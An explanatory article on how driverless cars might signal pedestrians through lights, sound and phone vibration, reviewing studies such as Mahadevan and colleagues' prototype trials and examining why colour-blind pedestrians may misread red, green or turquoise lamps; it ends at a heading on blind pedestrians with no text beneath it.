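# Limits of light, sound and vibration as signals from driverless cars to pedestrians

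## What does a driverless car try to tell a pedestrian, and how?

A driverless car, also called an autonomous or automated vehicle in research papers, drives itself with nobody at the controls. It therefore has no driver to wave a pedestrian across the road or nod to show that he has seen her. To make up for this, carmakers and university researchers have since the mid-2010s proposed devices that signal to people outside the car: light strips, screens, projectors, loudspeakers, and warnings sent to the pedestrian's own phone. The technical name for such a device is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), or external interface for short.

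Google filed the first known patent on the idea in 2013, according to *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications. Few papers appeared before 2017, but researchers have published roughly 90 to 100 a year since 2019. They still disagree about whether pedestrians need these devices.

A pedestrian receives each signal through a channel, which can be sight, hearing or touch. No channel works for everyone. A blind pedestrian cannot see a lamp, a passing lorry can drown out a chime, and a pedestrian may not feel a phone buzz at the bottom of a bag.

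### What the pedestrian reads from the car's movement

A pedestrian is standing at the kerb of a city street, at a spot with no zebra crossing or traffic light. A driverless car is coming at 50 km/h, or nearly 14 metres per second, and she has to decide whether to step out.

A pedestrian can get most of the information she needs from a car's speed, braking and distance. What she infers from these, without any added signal, is called movement cues. The most important is the car's distance or the number of seconds until it arrives, according to a survey of the field, *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). People do not read this cue perfectly. When the time to arrival is the same, more pedestrians cross in front of faster cars, probably because a faster car is further away and the longer gap looks safer. A car four seconds away is 56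 metres off at 50 km/h but only 33 metres off at 30 km/h.

Pedestrians feel comfortable and set off quickly when a car slows early and gently. In its 2018 guidance for designers of external interfaces, *Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication from automated vehicles*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats the car's motion as the most certain signal a driver gives, because it shows what the driver is actually doing.

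A driverless car that holds its speed is easy for a pedestrian to interpret, but one that slows down is harder. As Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All*, a car that slows 30 metres away may be giving way, or its software may be proceeding cautiously or have low confidence in its reading of the scene. They therefore studied only yielding cars, where an extra signal can add the most.

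### What a driver would have added

A human driver might wave, nod or make eye contact with a pedestrian. ISO notes that the driver aims these gestures at one person, unlike a car's ordinary signals, such as brake lights and horns, which go out to everyone.

The loss is easy to overrate, though, because pedestrians often can't see the driver anyway. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, showed people photographs of a car at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, and in nine kinds of light. One group of 180 had to say whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and another group of 180 where the driver was looking. The first group answered "I can't see" 71% of the time and the second group 87% of the time. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see". Yet before the test, 66% of participants said they try to make eye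 contact when they cross, and 79% believed they could do so through a windscreen, a share that fell to 53% afterwards.

These were still photographs on a home computer, and a moving head on a real street might be somewhat easier to spot. That would make little difference, because pedestrians have usually decided whether to cross before the car is close enough for them to see the driver's face. A car at 50 km/h covers its last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. AlAdawy and colleagues calculate that even at 20 mph (32 km/h) it takes only 3.3 seconds, which is less time than pedestrians want before they start to cross.

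Field experiments have given mixed results. In the 2016 "ghost driver" study, which AlAdawy and colleagues summarise, most pedestrians managed to cross in front of a seemingly empty car by relying on its movement alone, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed that the driver was missing. In another experiment, which used a dummy steering wheel and hid the real one, many participants indicated that they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nothing confirmed that it had detected them. People may look for the driver mainly when the car does something unexpected, which would explain both results. If so, an external interface would only need to cover the last seconds of an encounter with a car that is slowing, creeping or standing still for no obvious reason.

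### Awareness, intent and instructions

Two messages could fill that gap. The first, awareness, is that the car has detected the pedestrian, and it stands in for eye contact. The second, intent, is what the car will do next, such as stop, keep going or pull away.

Designers have mostly chosen to signal the car's intent. In *Taming the eHMI jungle*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) sorted 70 designs from papers, patents and carmakers' publicity, and found that 39 signalled intent when the right of way was in question. Awareness is harder to signal safely. ISO gives the example of a light meant to show a pedestrian that the car has detected her. A nearby motorcyclist sees the same light, thinks it is meant for him and acts on it, although the car has not detected him.

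A car's message can also either describe what the car is doing or about to do (a state message, such as "stopping") or tell the pedestrian what to do (an instruction, such as "cross"). About 29% of the designs that Dey and colleagues examined gave advice or instructions, but most reviewers now advise against this, as does ISO's 2018 guidance.

One reason is that several people may see the signal. Two thirds of the 70 designs broadcast to everyone in view. Suppose a woman is waiting on the near kerb and a man on the far one, with a second lane of moving traffic between him and the car. "Cross" is reasonable advice to her, but he could be killed if he followed it, whereas "Stopping" is true for both of them.

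The car also has no control over other traffic, so inviting a pedestrian to cross can be dangerous. ISO describes campaigns in Israel and Sweden to stop human drivers from doing this, after several accidents in which drivers waved schoolchildren across without realising that other cars were speeding through the next lane. If a pedestrian follows an instruction on a car's display to cross and another vehicle hits her, Dey and colleagues warn that whoever built the display may be held responsible. Turn signals and brake lights on existing cars avoid this problem because they show only what the vehicle is doing or about to do, and leave other people to decide how to respond.

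Tran and colleagues acknowledge that pedestrians in some experiments prefer direct instructions, although the reviews they compared favour state messages. The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. A pedestrian may well take a state message such as "stopping" as an invitation to walk, a problem that Dey and colleagues ran into when they tried to classify the designs. A state message may protect the manufacturer from the accusation that it sent someone into traffic, but the pedestrian can still conclude that it is safe to cross and forget about cars in the second lane.

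### Light, sound and touch

The most common visual design is a light band, a strip of lamps on the bumper, on the windscreen or all round the car. Colley and colleagues used a typical one, a cyan band on all four sides that pulses slowly to signal that the car will give way. The band uses no words, so children and people who do not speak the local language can use it, but pedestrians have to learn what the pulsing means.

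Text displays avoid that problem for people who can read them. Nissan's IDS concept car put written messages on the windscreen, and other designs use symbols or a smile on the front grille. A projector can also put the message on the road, as in Mercedes-Benz's F015 concept car, which cast an illuminated crosswalk in front of itself. Dey and colleagues doubt that the projection would look the same in bright daylight, or on a road covered with mud, water or snow.

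Sound can take the form of a bell or chime, a continuous hum, or speech such as a recorded voice saying "stopping". Pedestrians already hear an artificial hum from electric cars, which are so quiet at low speed that regulators require them to make a noise with an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS). ISO recommended visual signals in 2018, partly because any further sound would conflict with the AVAS, but visual signals don't help pedestrians who cannot see.

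A driverless car is not in contact with the pedestrian, so to signal by touch it needs a device that she carries or wears, such as a phone, a watch or a vibrating wristband. The car and the device also need a vehicle-to-pedestrian (V2P) link, a radio or network connection that lets them exchange positions or warnings. In a 2017 concept from the technology companies Cohda Wireless and Telstra, the pedestrian's own device warned her by sight, sound and vibration together. A personal device can address one person without confusing others nearby, which is hard to do with a lamp on a bumper, but every pedestrian has to carry one.

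Researchers have studied light and displays far more than sound or touch. Tran and colleagues counted 163 papers on light, 153 on displays and 37 on projection, compared with 44 on sound and 27 on wearables. The number on touch must be lower than 27, because the wearables category includes phones, clothing and augmented-reality equipment, and much of that is visual.

Few papers focused on pedestrians who cannot rely on sight. Eleven focused on differences in ability, which included wheelchair use as well as impaired vision or hearing, and four focused on distraction. These counts are probably a little low, because Tran and colleagues identified the groups studied from titles and abstracts alone, which may not mention blind participants. Even if the true number for ability were three times as high, it would be a small fraction of the number of papers on lights.

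### How researchers test a signal

The cheapest method is to show people photographs or video and ask what they would do. It reaches many people quickly, and every participant sees the same car. But nobody has to step off a kerb, and the screen fixes the brightness, the viewing angle and often where participants look. AlAdawy and colleagues, for instance, told their participants to look only at the car in question, which suits a test of what people can see through a windscreen but would be a poor way to test whether they notice a lamp.

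Virtual reality lets the participant walk. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, 40 people wore headsets and crossed a simulated two-lane road inside a real space of about 7 by 2 metres. Human-driven and driverless cars passed until, after 18 seconds, the next driverless car in the near lane stopped. Some trials added bystanders, and others added a cyclist who cut across the participant's path. With the light band on, participants felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less mentally demanding. Researchers can use virtual reality to stage dangerous situations safely and repeat them exactly. It cannot show how people behave when a mistake would injure them, or how the light looks in low sun through real rain.

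In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a real vehicle or its signal on a real street, and the participants believe that it is automatic. This captures natural reactions, including those of passers-by who do not know they are in a study, but the reasons for them are harder to learn. The "ghost driver" researchers interviewed pedestrians only after they had crossed, so it was unclear when the pedestrians had noticed the empty seat and whether it had influenced them.

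Trials with working driverless cars on public roads come closest to showing how pedestrians respond to the cars' signals in everyday traffic. But they are expensive, the weather and traffic change from one encounter to the next, and serious conflicts are too rare for a short trial to record many.

The choice of method seems to affect the results. According to an earlier review cited by Tran and colleagues, virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour external interfaces, while studies using physical prototypes or Wizard-of-Oz methods give mixed and sometimes inconclusive results. Better equipment will not make up for participants' lack of experience. Many have never encountered a driverless car, so their answers are partly guesses about an unfamiliar future, as Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021) observe in *eHMI*.

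Dey and colleagues found evaluations for only 20 of the 70 designs they reviewed. All 20 evaluations involved one driverless car and one other road user, and 17 took place only in good weather.

### Five links between the car and the pedestrian

A signal has to get through five steps before it can help the pedestrian at the kerb:

1. The car must emit it. That requires working equipment, and software that has detected the pedestrian and chosen the right message.
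2. It must reach her. Light needs a clear line of sight, sound has to carry over the street, and a vibration needs a connected device against the body.
3. She must notice it among everything else she is seeing, hearing and feeling.
4. She must understand it, including whether it concerns her.
5. It must arrive in time to affect her decision.

The signal fails if any one of its five steps fails. If each step worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the whole signal would work only about 77% of the time.

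The timing of a signal is easy to overlook. A car braking fairly gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop. A lamp that lights up when braking begins can therefore save a pedestrian several seconds of doubt, compared with almost none if it lights up only once the car has stopped. Dey and colleagues found that none of the 70 designs specified what triggers the change from one signal to the next, or how the timing relates to a visible change in speed.

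Collisions in ordinary traffic give some idea of how much the earlier links matter. Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, cite an analysis that traced about 53% of the pedestrian collisions it covered to critical safety information that nobody signalled or that the pedestrian did not recognise. This figure combines failures at different links, which need different remedies. For example, a brighter lamp may help a pedestrian who overlooked the signal but not one who misread it.

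## What did pedestrians say when light, sound and vibration were tested together?

In *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) had the same pedestrians compare lights, spoken messages and a vibrating phone. The study is an early source of the now-standard objections to each channel: colour-blind, blind and distracted people miss a light, several cars talking at once are hard to follow, and a buzzing phone could mean many things. Later researchers have tested each objection more directly. The original study rests on the opinions of 20 people who tried the signals and on sketches by ten others.

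### Sketches from ten designers

The researchers first recruited 12 people with experience designing user interfaces, from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and kept the data from ten. Each had 30 minutes to produce three designs that would convey the car's awareness and intent to someone crossing a street. They worked on drawings of a junction and stuck labels such as "LED", "speaker" and "haptic feedback" (a signal by touch) where each device would go. They then ranked their own designs for eight situations, including a jaywalker stepping out and road conditions too poor for the car to stop.

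The session produced 34 designs. All of them signalled intent, and 22 also signalled awareness. Mahadevan's (2019) master's thesis, *Exploring the Design of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, describes the study in more detail and breaks the designs down by device. LED lights signalled intent in 14 designs and speakers in 11, but touch in only one. Displays were the most common choice for signalling awareness, appearing in nine designs, while a speaker and touch were each used in one.

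Most participants relied on light, though the materials may have encouraged this a little, because three of the eight labels stood for visual devices, one for sound and one for touch. Some participants added sound or touch for people with impaired sight, and one sent beeps to the earphones of distracted pedestrians.

### Four prototypes

From the sketches the researchers built four prototypes, which differed mainly in where the devices sat. These are the versions they used on a real car:

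| Prototype | What the pedestrian saw | What she heard | What she felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only | LED strip on the car: red (do not cross), blue (the car has seen you), green (safe to cross), yellow (about to start) | Speaker on the car: "stopping", "start" | Nothing |
| Car and street | Three LEDs beside her, in traffic-light colours | Speaker on the car: "I see you", "cross" | Nothing |
| Car and pedestrian | Animated face on the front of the car, with eyes that turned towards her | Nothing | Phone vibrated when it was safe to cross |
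| Mixed | The three LEDs, and a printed hand on the car that waved her across | Phone: "I can see you" | Nothing |

No prototype combined light, sound and vibration, although each participant tried all three during a session. In the mixed prototype, the phone used speech but did not vibrate. Mahadevan and colleagues class both the waving hand and the vibrating phone as "physical" cues, but a pedestrian sees the hand rather than feels it.

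All four prototypes also told pedestrians when it was safe to cross. Reviewers now mostly advise against this, and the participants' comments show why. Five of the ten people in the car trial felt that the interfaces reduced their responsibility for the decision. One said that if the car gave every signal to cross and something went wrong, the car would be entirely to blame.

### A Segway in a corridor and a car in a car park

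In the first trial, a researcher used a remote control to steer a Segway, a small self-balancing electric vehicle, along an empty corridor at 5 km/h, about walking pace. Ten people aged 18 to 65 took part. When a researcher said "Go", they came up to the corridor, looked at the Segway and said whether they would cross. Those who chose to cross then walked in front of it.

Few people are much afraid of a Segway, so the researchers ran a second trial with a car and ten more people. They drove the car at 10 km/h in a closed-off part of a car park, in the evening so that the lights would be clearly visible. The university's ethics board did not allow anyone to cross in front of the car, so participants stood with their backs to it, turned round when it honked, and gave a thumbs-up if they would have crossed.

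Both were Wizard-of-Oz studies. In the car, one researcher drove while another worked the signals, but participants were told that the car was driving itself and that the two were there to collect data. In the script that Mahadevan reproduces, they were also told that a driver would stay on board in case of an emergency, so they were judging a supposedly self-driving car with a person in the driver's seat.

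In each session, the vehicle approached ten times, twice with no interface and then twice with each prototype, in random order. It stopped on one run of each pair. Before each prototype, participants received a sheet explaining what every colour, word and movement meant.

These conditions favoured the signals. At 10 km/h a car takes nearly 11 seconds to cover 30 metres, five times as long as at 50 km/h, so participants had plenty of time to look and listen. They also had no other traffic to watch and knew that a signal was coming. A signal that worked well here might therefore fail on a busy street, and one that confused people here would probably confuse more of them there.

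### Did the signals help?

On average, participants in both trials rated all four prototypes better than the vehicle alone. Mahadevan and colleagues also report that participants made fewer wrong decisions with the interfaces than without them. A wrong decision meant crossing in front of a vehicle that did not stop, or staying put when it did.

Practice could explain some of this improvement, because the runs without an interface always came first, when participants were still getting used to the task and the vehicle. Each trial also had only 20 decisions per prototype, so each wrong decision added five percentage points to the error rate.

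Movement cues remained important with or without an interface. In the runs without one, nine out of ten participants gave the vehicle's speed and stopping distance as reasons for their confidence in what it had detected and would do. Even with an interface, one person in the Segway trial sometimes crossed before some or all of the signals had appeared, explaining that the vehicle's speed and distance mattered most. Another thought that pedestrians would need strong signals only while driverless cars were new. Mahadevan and colleagues compare the interfaces to training wheels, which people could do without once they had learnt how the cars behave.

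### Which signals did people prefer?

In the Segway trial, six of the ten participants ranked the LED strip as the best signal of awareness, and seven ranked it best for intent. But five reportedly named the waving hand as the best signal of intent. That makes 12 choices from ten people, so either some participants named two signals or one of the counts is wrong.

In the car trial, six of ten participants liked sound as a signal that the car was aware of them. One described hearing "I see you" and "cross" as a direct acknowledgement from the car.

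Figures from ten people are very rough. If six of ten randomly chosen pedestrians prefer something, the share among all pedestrians could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. These participants were not a random sample either, since the researchers found them through posters around a university campus, social media and word of mouth. The favourite prototype changed from the mixed one in the Segway trial (six of ten) to the car-and-street one in the car trial (five of ten).

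Participants agreed more about which prototype was least effective than about which was most effective. Five of ten in the Segway trial and six of ten in the car trial chose the car-and-pedestrian prototype, which combined animated eyes with a vibrating phone, as the least effective. If all 20 had picked at random from the four prototypes, the chance of 11 or more choosing the same one would be under 2%. The dislike was therefore probably real, but these results don't show whether participants disliked the eyes or the phone.

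### The objection to lights

Participants often remarked, on behalf of others, that visual signals would be no use to people who are colour-blind, visually impaired or distracted. Mahadevan acknowledges an "inherent bias" in the studies because every participant could see, which may have made the lights more popular. The questionnaires did not ask about eyesight, colour vision or hearing, so a participant may have been colour-blind without the researchers knowing.

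The objection is still reasonable, and for blind pedestrians it hardly needs testing. But the study doesn't show how often a colour-blind person would misread the strip or someone looking at a phone would miss it.

People who could see the strip clearly could still have trouble understanding its colours. One participant in the car trial complained of too many colours and of having to check the explanatory sheet, adding, "In reality, I cannot bring a sheet." When Mahadevan later recreated the prototypes in virtual reality, red on the strip meant that the car was not stopping. Some participants found this backwards because red brake lights mean that a car is slowing down.

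### The objection to sound

Several participants doubted that spoken messages would work on a real street. If driverless cars arrived together and each spoke to the pedestrians around it, they could create what the researchers called a "cacophony", and a pedestrian could not tell which car had told her to cross.

The trials used only one vehicle, so they could not test how the sound would work with several. People liked the sound when they heard it but expected problems in other situations. Those expectations are weaker evidence than complaints about the sound itself, and they concern a different problem, because a pleasant voice can still be useless when several cars use it.

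Sending the message to the pedestrian's phone might avoid the confusion. In a short companion paper, *Can Interfaces Facilitate Communication in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction?* (2018), the same researchers report that five of the ten participants in the car trial preferred to hear the message from the phone. They thought this more practical because background noise, distance and other cars would interfere with a loudspeaker on the vehicle. Four preferred to hear it from the car, perhaps because a voice from the car seems more closely tied to what the car is doing than a message relayed by a phone. A pedestrian might therefore hear the phone clearly but still hesitate to act on it.

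### The objection to vibration

Participants complained that the phone's vibration was so subtle they were sometimes unsure whether it had happened, and that in everyday life they might mistake it for a text message.

The first complaint came from direct experience, which makes it stronger. Participants were holding the phone and waiting for it to vibrate, and a phone in a coat pocket would presumably be harder to feel. The second was a prediction, since in the trials the phone vibrated only to signal that it was safe to cross. Mahadevan suggests that a smartwatch might cause less confusion because people associate it less with incoming messages, but many watches vibrate for messages too.

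The low ranking of the whole prototype is poor evidence against vibration, because the phone was paired with the animated face, the worst-performing signal in both trials. The face's eyes moved from side to side and then followed the participant, but one person objected that it was impossible to know whether the eyes were looking at them or at someone nearby. The eyes conveyed the car's awareness and the phone its intent, so a participant who distrusted the eyes had only the vibration to rely on. Another participant liked the phone for its simplicity: "It's a yes or no, vibrating or not."

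Better evidence comes from the virtual-reality version, in which ten people stood at a simulated crossing and held a real phone. When Mahadevan asked them about the four signals individually, five named the vibration as the least effective signal of intent, and six named the face as the least effective signal of awareness. Still, when the car stopped, they rated their comfort at an average of 3.44 out of 5 with the prototype's face and phone, compared with 2.46 for a driverless car with no interface.

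### Too many cues

The mixed prototype was meant to combine the strengths of the others. One participant in the Segway trial liked it because several signals gave more reassurance that it was safe to go. The researchers suggest that someone who missed one signal could rely on the others. In the car trial, several people complained that there were too many signals. "I had to wait for all of them," one said, explaining that the light came first, then the phone and then the hand.

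Both reactions make sense because participants used the signals differently. Extra signals help a pedestrian who acts on the first clear one, since any one may be enough. A pedestrian who waits for all of them to agree can't start until the slowest has finished, and a single failure may keep her on the kerb. The mixed prototype made the choice harder because its signals carried different messages. The light and the hand both indicated when to cross, while the phone indicated only that the car had seen her, so neither of the others could replace the phone's message if she missed it.

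Mahadevan and colleagues concluded that interfaces should combine channels, but that too many cues might overload some pedestrians, particularly older ones. They could not say how many would be too many. In a later virtual-reality study by Mahadevan, 12 people faced four vehicles at a time and did not report being overloaded. Many ignored the signals they did not need. However, they had more chance to learn which signals those were, because each person encountered the mixed prototype in 18 runs, compared with two in the car park.

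## Why can colour-blind pedestrians misread coloured lights?

Participants in Mahadevan's trials expected colour-blind pedestrians to have trouble with the LED strip, and the way the eye detects colour suggests they were right. Colour blindness, or colour vision deficiency, is a reduced ability to tell certain colours apart. About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women have it, according to *Colour vision in the workplace*, a fact sheet from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. In a crowd with equal numbers of men and women, that is about 1 person in 23. Most of them see many colours but confuse some of those used in traffic signals, and very few see only shades of grey.

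### How the eye separates red from green

The retina has three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells that make colour vision possible. S cones respond most to short wavelengths (violet and blue), M cones to medium ones (green) and L cones to slightly longer ones (yellow-green, although people often call them "red" cones). A dim green light and a bright red one can produce the same response in a single type of cone, so the brain works out the colour by comparing the responses of different types.

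Each main form of colour vision deficiency involves a different type of cone. The percentages are typical for men of European descent:

| Form | Missing or altered cones | How common | Colours that can look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protan | L | About 2% of men | Red, yellow and green, with reds also looking dim |
| Deutan | M | About 6% of men | Red, yellow and green |
| Tritan | S | Rare in both sexes | Blue and green |

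Men have protan and deutan deficiencies far more often than women because the genes for L and M cones are on the X chromosome. A woman with a faulty gene on one X chromosome usually has a working copy on the other, but a man has only one X chromosome.

Some people, called dichromats, lack one type of cone. More often, a person has all three types, but the L and M cones respond to almost the same wavelengths, so comparing their responses is less useful for distinguishing colours. Many people with this milder deficiency can tell a strong red from a strong green at close range, but they have more trouble with small, faint or distant lights.

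Yellow, orange and red light hardly stimulates the S cones, so people tell these colours apart by comparing the L and M responses. A deutan dichromat has no M cones, so he cannot make that comparison. To him, a red lamp and a yellow one differ mainly in brightness, and they would match if the red lamp were bright enough. A green LED stimulates his S cones slightly, so it looks a little paler than the other two, but still yellowish.

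A protan dichromat has the same difficulty, and red lamps also look dimmer to him than to other people because he has no L cones, the type most sensitive to red light, and his M cones respond to it only weakly. In bright sun, he might not notice that a red strip is lit.

### A traffic light and a strip that changes colour

Colour-blind people can read traffic lights largely because each light has its own position. The Wikipedia article *Color blindness* explains that most British traffic lights are stacked vertically on a black board with a white border, so dichromats can look for the lit lamp's position on the board. Without this cue, they may confuse red or amber with a sodium street lamp, and green with a dirty white lamp. The article describes this as a risk on fast, undulating roads, where drivers cannot use the angle of the light as a clue.

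An LED strip that changes colour in place has no top and bottom lights to tell apart by position. A strip on a driverless car might be red when the car is not stopping, green when it has stopped and yellow when it is about to start. A deutan dichromat waiting at the kerb would see dull yellow as the car approaches, paler yellow if it stops and stronger yellow just before it pulls away. He may notice the changes if he watches the whole sequence, but if he looks up halfway through, he has to judge a single colour by its brightness, which also depends on the sunlight, the distance and how clean the strip is.

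His worst mistake is probably taking yellow for green, because the car is standing still in both cases, so its movement gives him no warning until it starts to roll. If he takes red for green, the car's steady speed should still warn him not to step out. If he takes green for red, he waits when he could have crossed.

The blue that Mahadevan's original strip used for "the car has seen you" would be much easier for him to recognise, because his S cones work normally. A designer could therefore replace red and green with blue and yellow, although in many countries blue lights are reserved for emergency vehicles.

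Researchers still test signals that rely on red and green. The 2024 review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes a 2023 experiment by Zhanguzhinova and colleagues in which lights switched between the two colours as the vehicle moved or stopped. The review reports smooth crossing and increased trust. Those benefits might not extend to pedestrians who cannot tell red from green.

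### Could a turquoise lamp look white?

Many designers avoid red and green by using turquoise or cyan, which are similar blue-green colours. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter report in *External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2020) that designers choose this colour because it has no meaning in current traffic and people can easily distinguish it from headlights. Werner's *New Colours for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared turquoise with yellow, mint green and purple or magenta, taking into account colour vision deficiency, attractiveness and the eye's sensitivity. Turquoise did best on most criteria, but it may not be the easiest colour for colour-blind people to recognise.

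Turquoise lamps can look colourless to dichromats. One wavelength, called the neutral point, stimulates a dichromat's two types of cone in the same ratio as white light does, so light of that wavelength looks white or grey. The neutral point is at about 492 nanometres for protan dichromats and 498 for deutan ones, and turquoise lamps have hues that correspond to roughly 490 to 500 nanometres.

The cyan on an ordinary computer screen looks nearly white to a protan dichromat, who has only S and M cones. If the ratio of S-cone to M-cone response is set to 1 for white, a standard conversion from screen colours gives about 1.2 for pure cyan, compared with about 10 for pure blue and 0.14 for pure yellow. A deutan dichromat has L cones instead of M cones, and the corresponding ratio for cyan is about 1.4, which would look pale blue.

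A dichromat could therefore plausibly mistake a turquoise lamp for a white one, especially on the front of a car, where headlights and daytime running lights are white. People with milder deficiencies would probably see a washed-out turquoise. These are predictions from optics, and finding out how often the mistake happens would require testing colour-blind people with real lamps. Werner recommends adjusting the proposed turquoise so that it is easier to tell from daylight white. Making it bluer would help dichromats most, because a greener turquoise could still fall on the deutan neutral point.

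Tran and colleagues report that several reviews call for internationally recognised colours for external interfaces and suggest cyan and white as examples. A dichromat can mistake cyan for white, so this is a poor pair if the difference between them carries a message. The danger is smaller if turquoise only marks a car as driving itself, because a pedestrian who mistakes the lamp for white just doesn't learn that the car is driverless. It is smaller still for the pulsing band that Colley and colleagues tested, because a dichromat could see the pulse whatever colour the band appeared to be.

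Turquoise may also be less neutral than its supporters hope, even for people with normal colour vision. Bazilinskyy, Kooijman, Dodou and de Winter tested red, green and cyan in an online experiment with 1,434 participants. Cyan and green both encouraged people to cross, with no significant difference between them. The cyan was a greenish shade, which may explain part of the result.

### An experiment that included colour-blind people

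Tran and colleagues found only 16 papers that examined the colour of external interfaces. Few studies report separate results for colour-blind participants, and the 2020 study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues may be the only one.

The researchers photographed a car with a rectangular display on its front bumper and made 729 versions of the photo, each with the display in a different colour. In the first experiment, online participants rated from 0 to 100 how intuitive each colour was for "please cross the road". In the second, participants rated the colours for "please do NOT cross the road". Each participant saw 100 randomly chosen images. Removing unreliable responses left 1,444 people in the first experiment and 1,326 in the second.

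Colours near pure green did best for "please cross", with median ratings of about 90, while cyan scored about 55. Colours near pure red did best for "please do NOT cross", also with medians of almost 90, but participants disagreed much more about them. Some rated green highly for that message, perhaps because they took it to mean the car was going. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, one participant asked, "For whom is red?" A pedestrian can recognise the colour and still not know whether it applies to her or to the car.

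The second experiment included a short version of the Ishihara test, in which people try to read numbers made of coloured dots. The researchers classified 61 participants as colour-blind because they failed at least three of the five relevant items. Their median ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of everyone else, but were less extreme for both red and green. Bazilinskyy and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent for people with and without colour blindness.

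That conclusion needs some caution, because a high correlation means that the two groups ranked the colours in a similar order. It can be high even if one group sees much less difference between red and green, as the less extreme ratings suggest. The 61 colour-blind participants each rated 100 of the 729 colours, so each colour received only about eight ratings from them. The researchers filled gaps by averaging the ratings of similar colours, which smooths out random variation and may have raised the correlation.

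Some of the 61 may not have been colour-blind. The test classified 2.6% of the women as colour-blind, about five times the usual rate. People took it on their own screens for 25 cents, and some may have clicked carelessly or had poor displays. Including people with normal vision would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Participants could also look at a still picture for as long as they liked. On a standard screen, pure green is more than three times as bright as pure red, so a colour-blind person could often have told the two apart by brightness. The experiment is decent evidence that colour-blind people associate red with stopping and green with going, as other people do. It did not test whether they can identify the colour of a strip on an approaching car.

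### Adding a second cue

The usual remedy is to convey the same information by something other than colour as well. *Subjects with colour vision deficiency in the community*, an article for family doctors, recommends adding a second cue whenever possible, especially a difference in lightness, and avoiding certain colours where this is impossible.

Brightness is easy to vary but hard to judge without a comparison. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft specification from a group of vehicle-lighting experts, would allow front marker lamps of 50 to 300 candela by day. If message lights varied that much between cars, a pedestrian could not learn that a particular brightness meant "stopping". A visible change in brightness on one car would be more useful, provided she was watching when it happened.

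The position of the lit lamp works well as a cue for colour-blind pedestrians at traffic lights, and a car could likewise use a separate lamp for each message. The lamps would need a visible frame or a standard layout, because at night a pedestrian may see only a point of light on a dark car and be unable to tell whether it is the upper or lower lamp.

Light patterns are a promising alternative because they don't rely on colour differences. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) describes a Wizard-of-Oz car, driven on a public road, that showed a shrinking light when slowing, a steady turquoise light when at rest and a blinking light when about to accelerate. A deutan pedestrian could tell these signals apart, including "at rest" and "about to start", which looked very similar on the strip that changed from green to yellow.

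Patterns take time to recognise, and their meanings are not obvious. A light that blinks once a second looks steady for the first half-second, and a pedestrian may need to watch for a full second to be sure. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Pedestrians also need to have learnt that blinking means the car is about to go, since a flash of the headlights on existing cars can mean "go ahead" or "get out of the way".

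Recent work suggests that people don't attach clear meanings to patterns alone. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 40 students videos of an approaching driverless car whose front lights either swept outwards or blinked. The pattern and the size of the lit area made little difference to whether participants would cross. Animation speed mattered more, but faster animation made people less likely to cross according to the paper's highlights and more likely according to its abstract. The lights had most influence when the car kept a constant speed. When it slowed down, people relied mainly on its movement. The students all reported normal or corrected vision, so the study cannot show whether colour-blind people use patterns differently.

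Regulation may also limit light patterns. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September 2026 proposal for United Nations rules that would require marker lamps to shine without flashing. That would prevent people from confusing them with turn signals, but a colour-blind pedestrian would have to recognise the lamp by its colour, position or shape.

Words and symbols solve the colour problem most directly. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) recommends using text and pictograms together, so that people who cannot read the words can use the picture. Both have to be large. *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation that a letter must be at least 15 centimetres tall and 9 wide for a pedestrian to see it from 30 metres, and a symbol at least 36 centimetres tall to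 be readable from 60. With letters that size, the word "STOPPING" would be more than 70 centimetres wide. It would fit on a bumper, but a pedestrian could read it only from about the point where a car at 50 km/h starts to brake gently, so anyone who needed to decide earlier would have to rely on the car's movement.

### Why people ask for green

Many pedestrians want displays to use green, the colour that causes trouble for colour-blind people. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, showed animations of six types of display to 90 people in China and kept 85 responses. Asked which features they would like, participants mentioned green 48 times and text 52 times. None of the participants had uncorrected eyesight problems, and the paper does not mention a test of colour vision.

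Their preference makes sense, because most people already associate green with permission to go. But this association gives a deutan pedestrian little help if the strip's other colours are red and yellow, because he may be unable to tell that the light is green.

The participants' ratings suggest that colour was not enough for people with normal vision either. All six displays used green when the pedestrian had right of way and red when she should wait, yet their average scores ranged from 2.51 out of 5 for the tick and cross to 4.09 for text. The traffic-light design scored 2.99. The tick and cross scored lowest even though a colour-blind person could easily tell their shapes apart. Guo and colleagues explain that participants needed extra time to work out whether symbols like these referred to the pedestrian or the car.

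Guo and colleagues suggest green text such as "Pedestrian First", which a colour-blind person could read without identifying the colour. "Stopping" in green letters would also work, and it avoids the drawbacks of an instruction. The letters would need to be bright, because the article for family doctors advises designers to avoid dark green text on a black background.

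## What does a blind or partially sighted pedestrian get from a visual signal?

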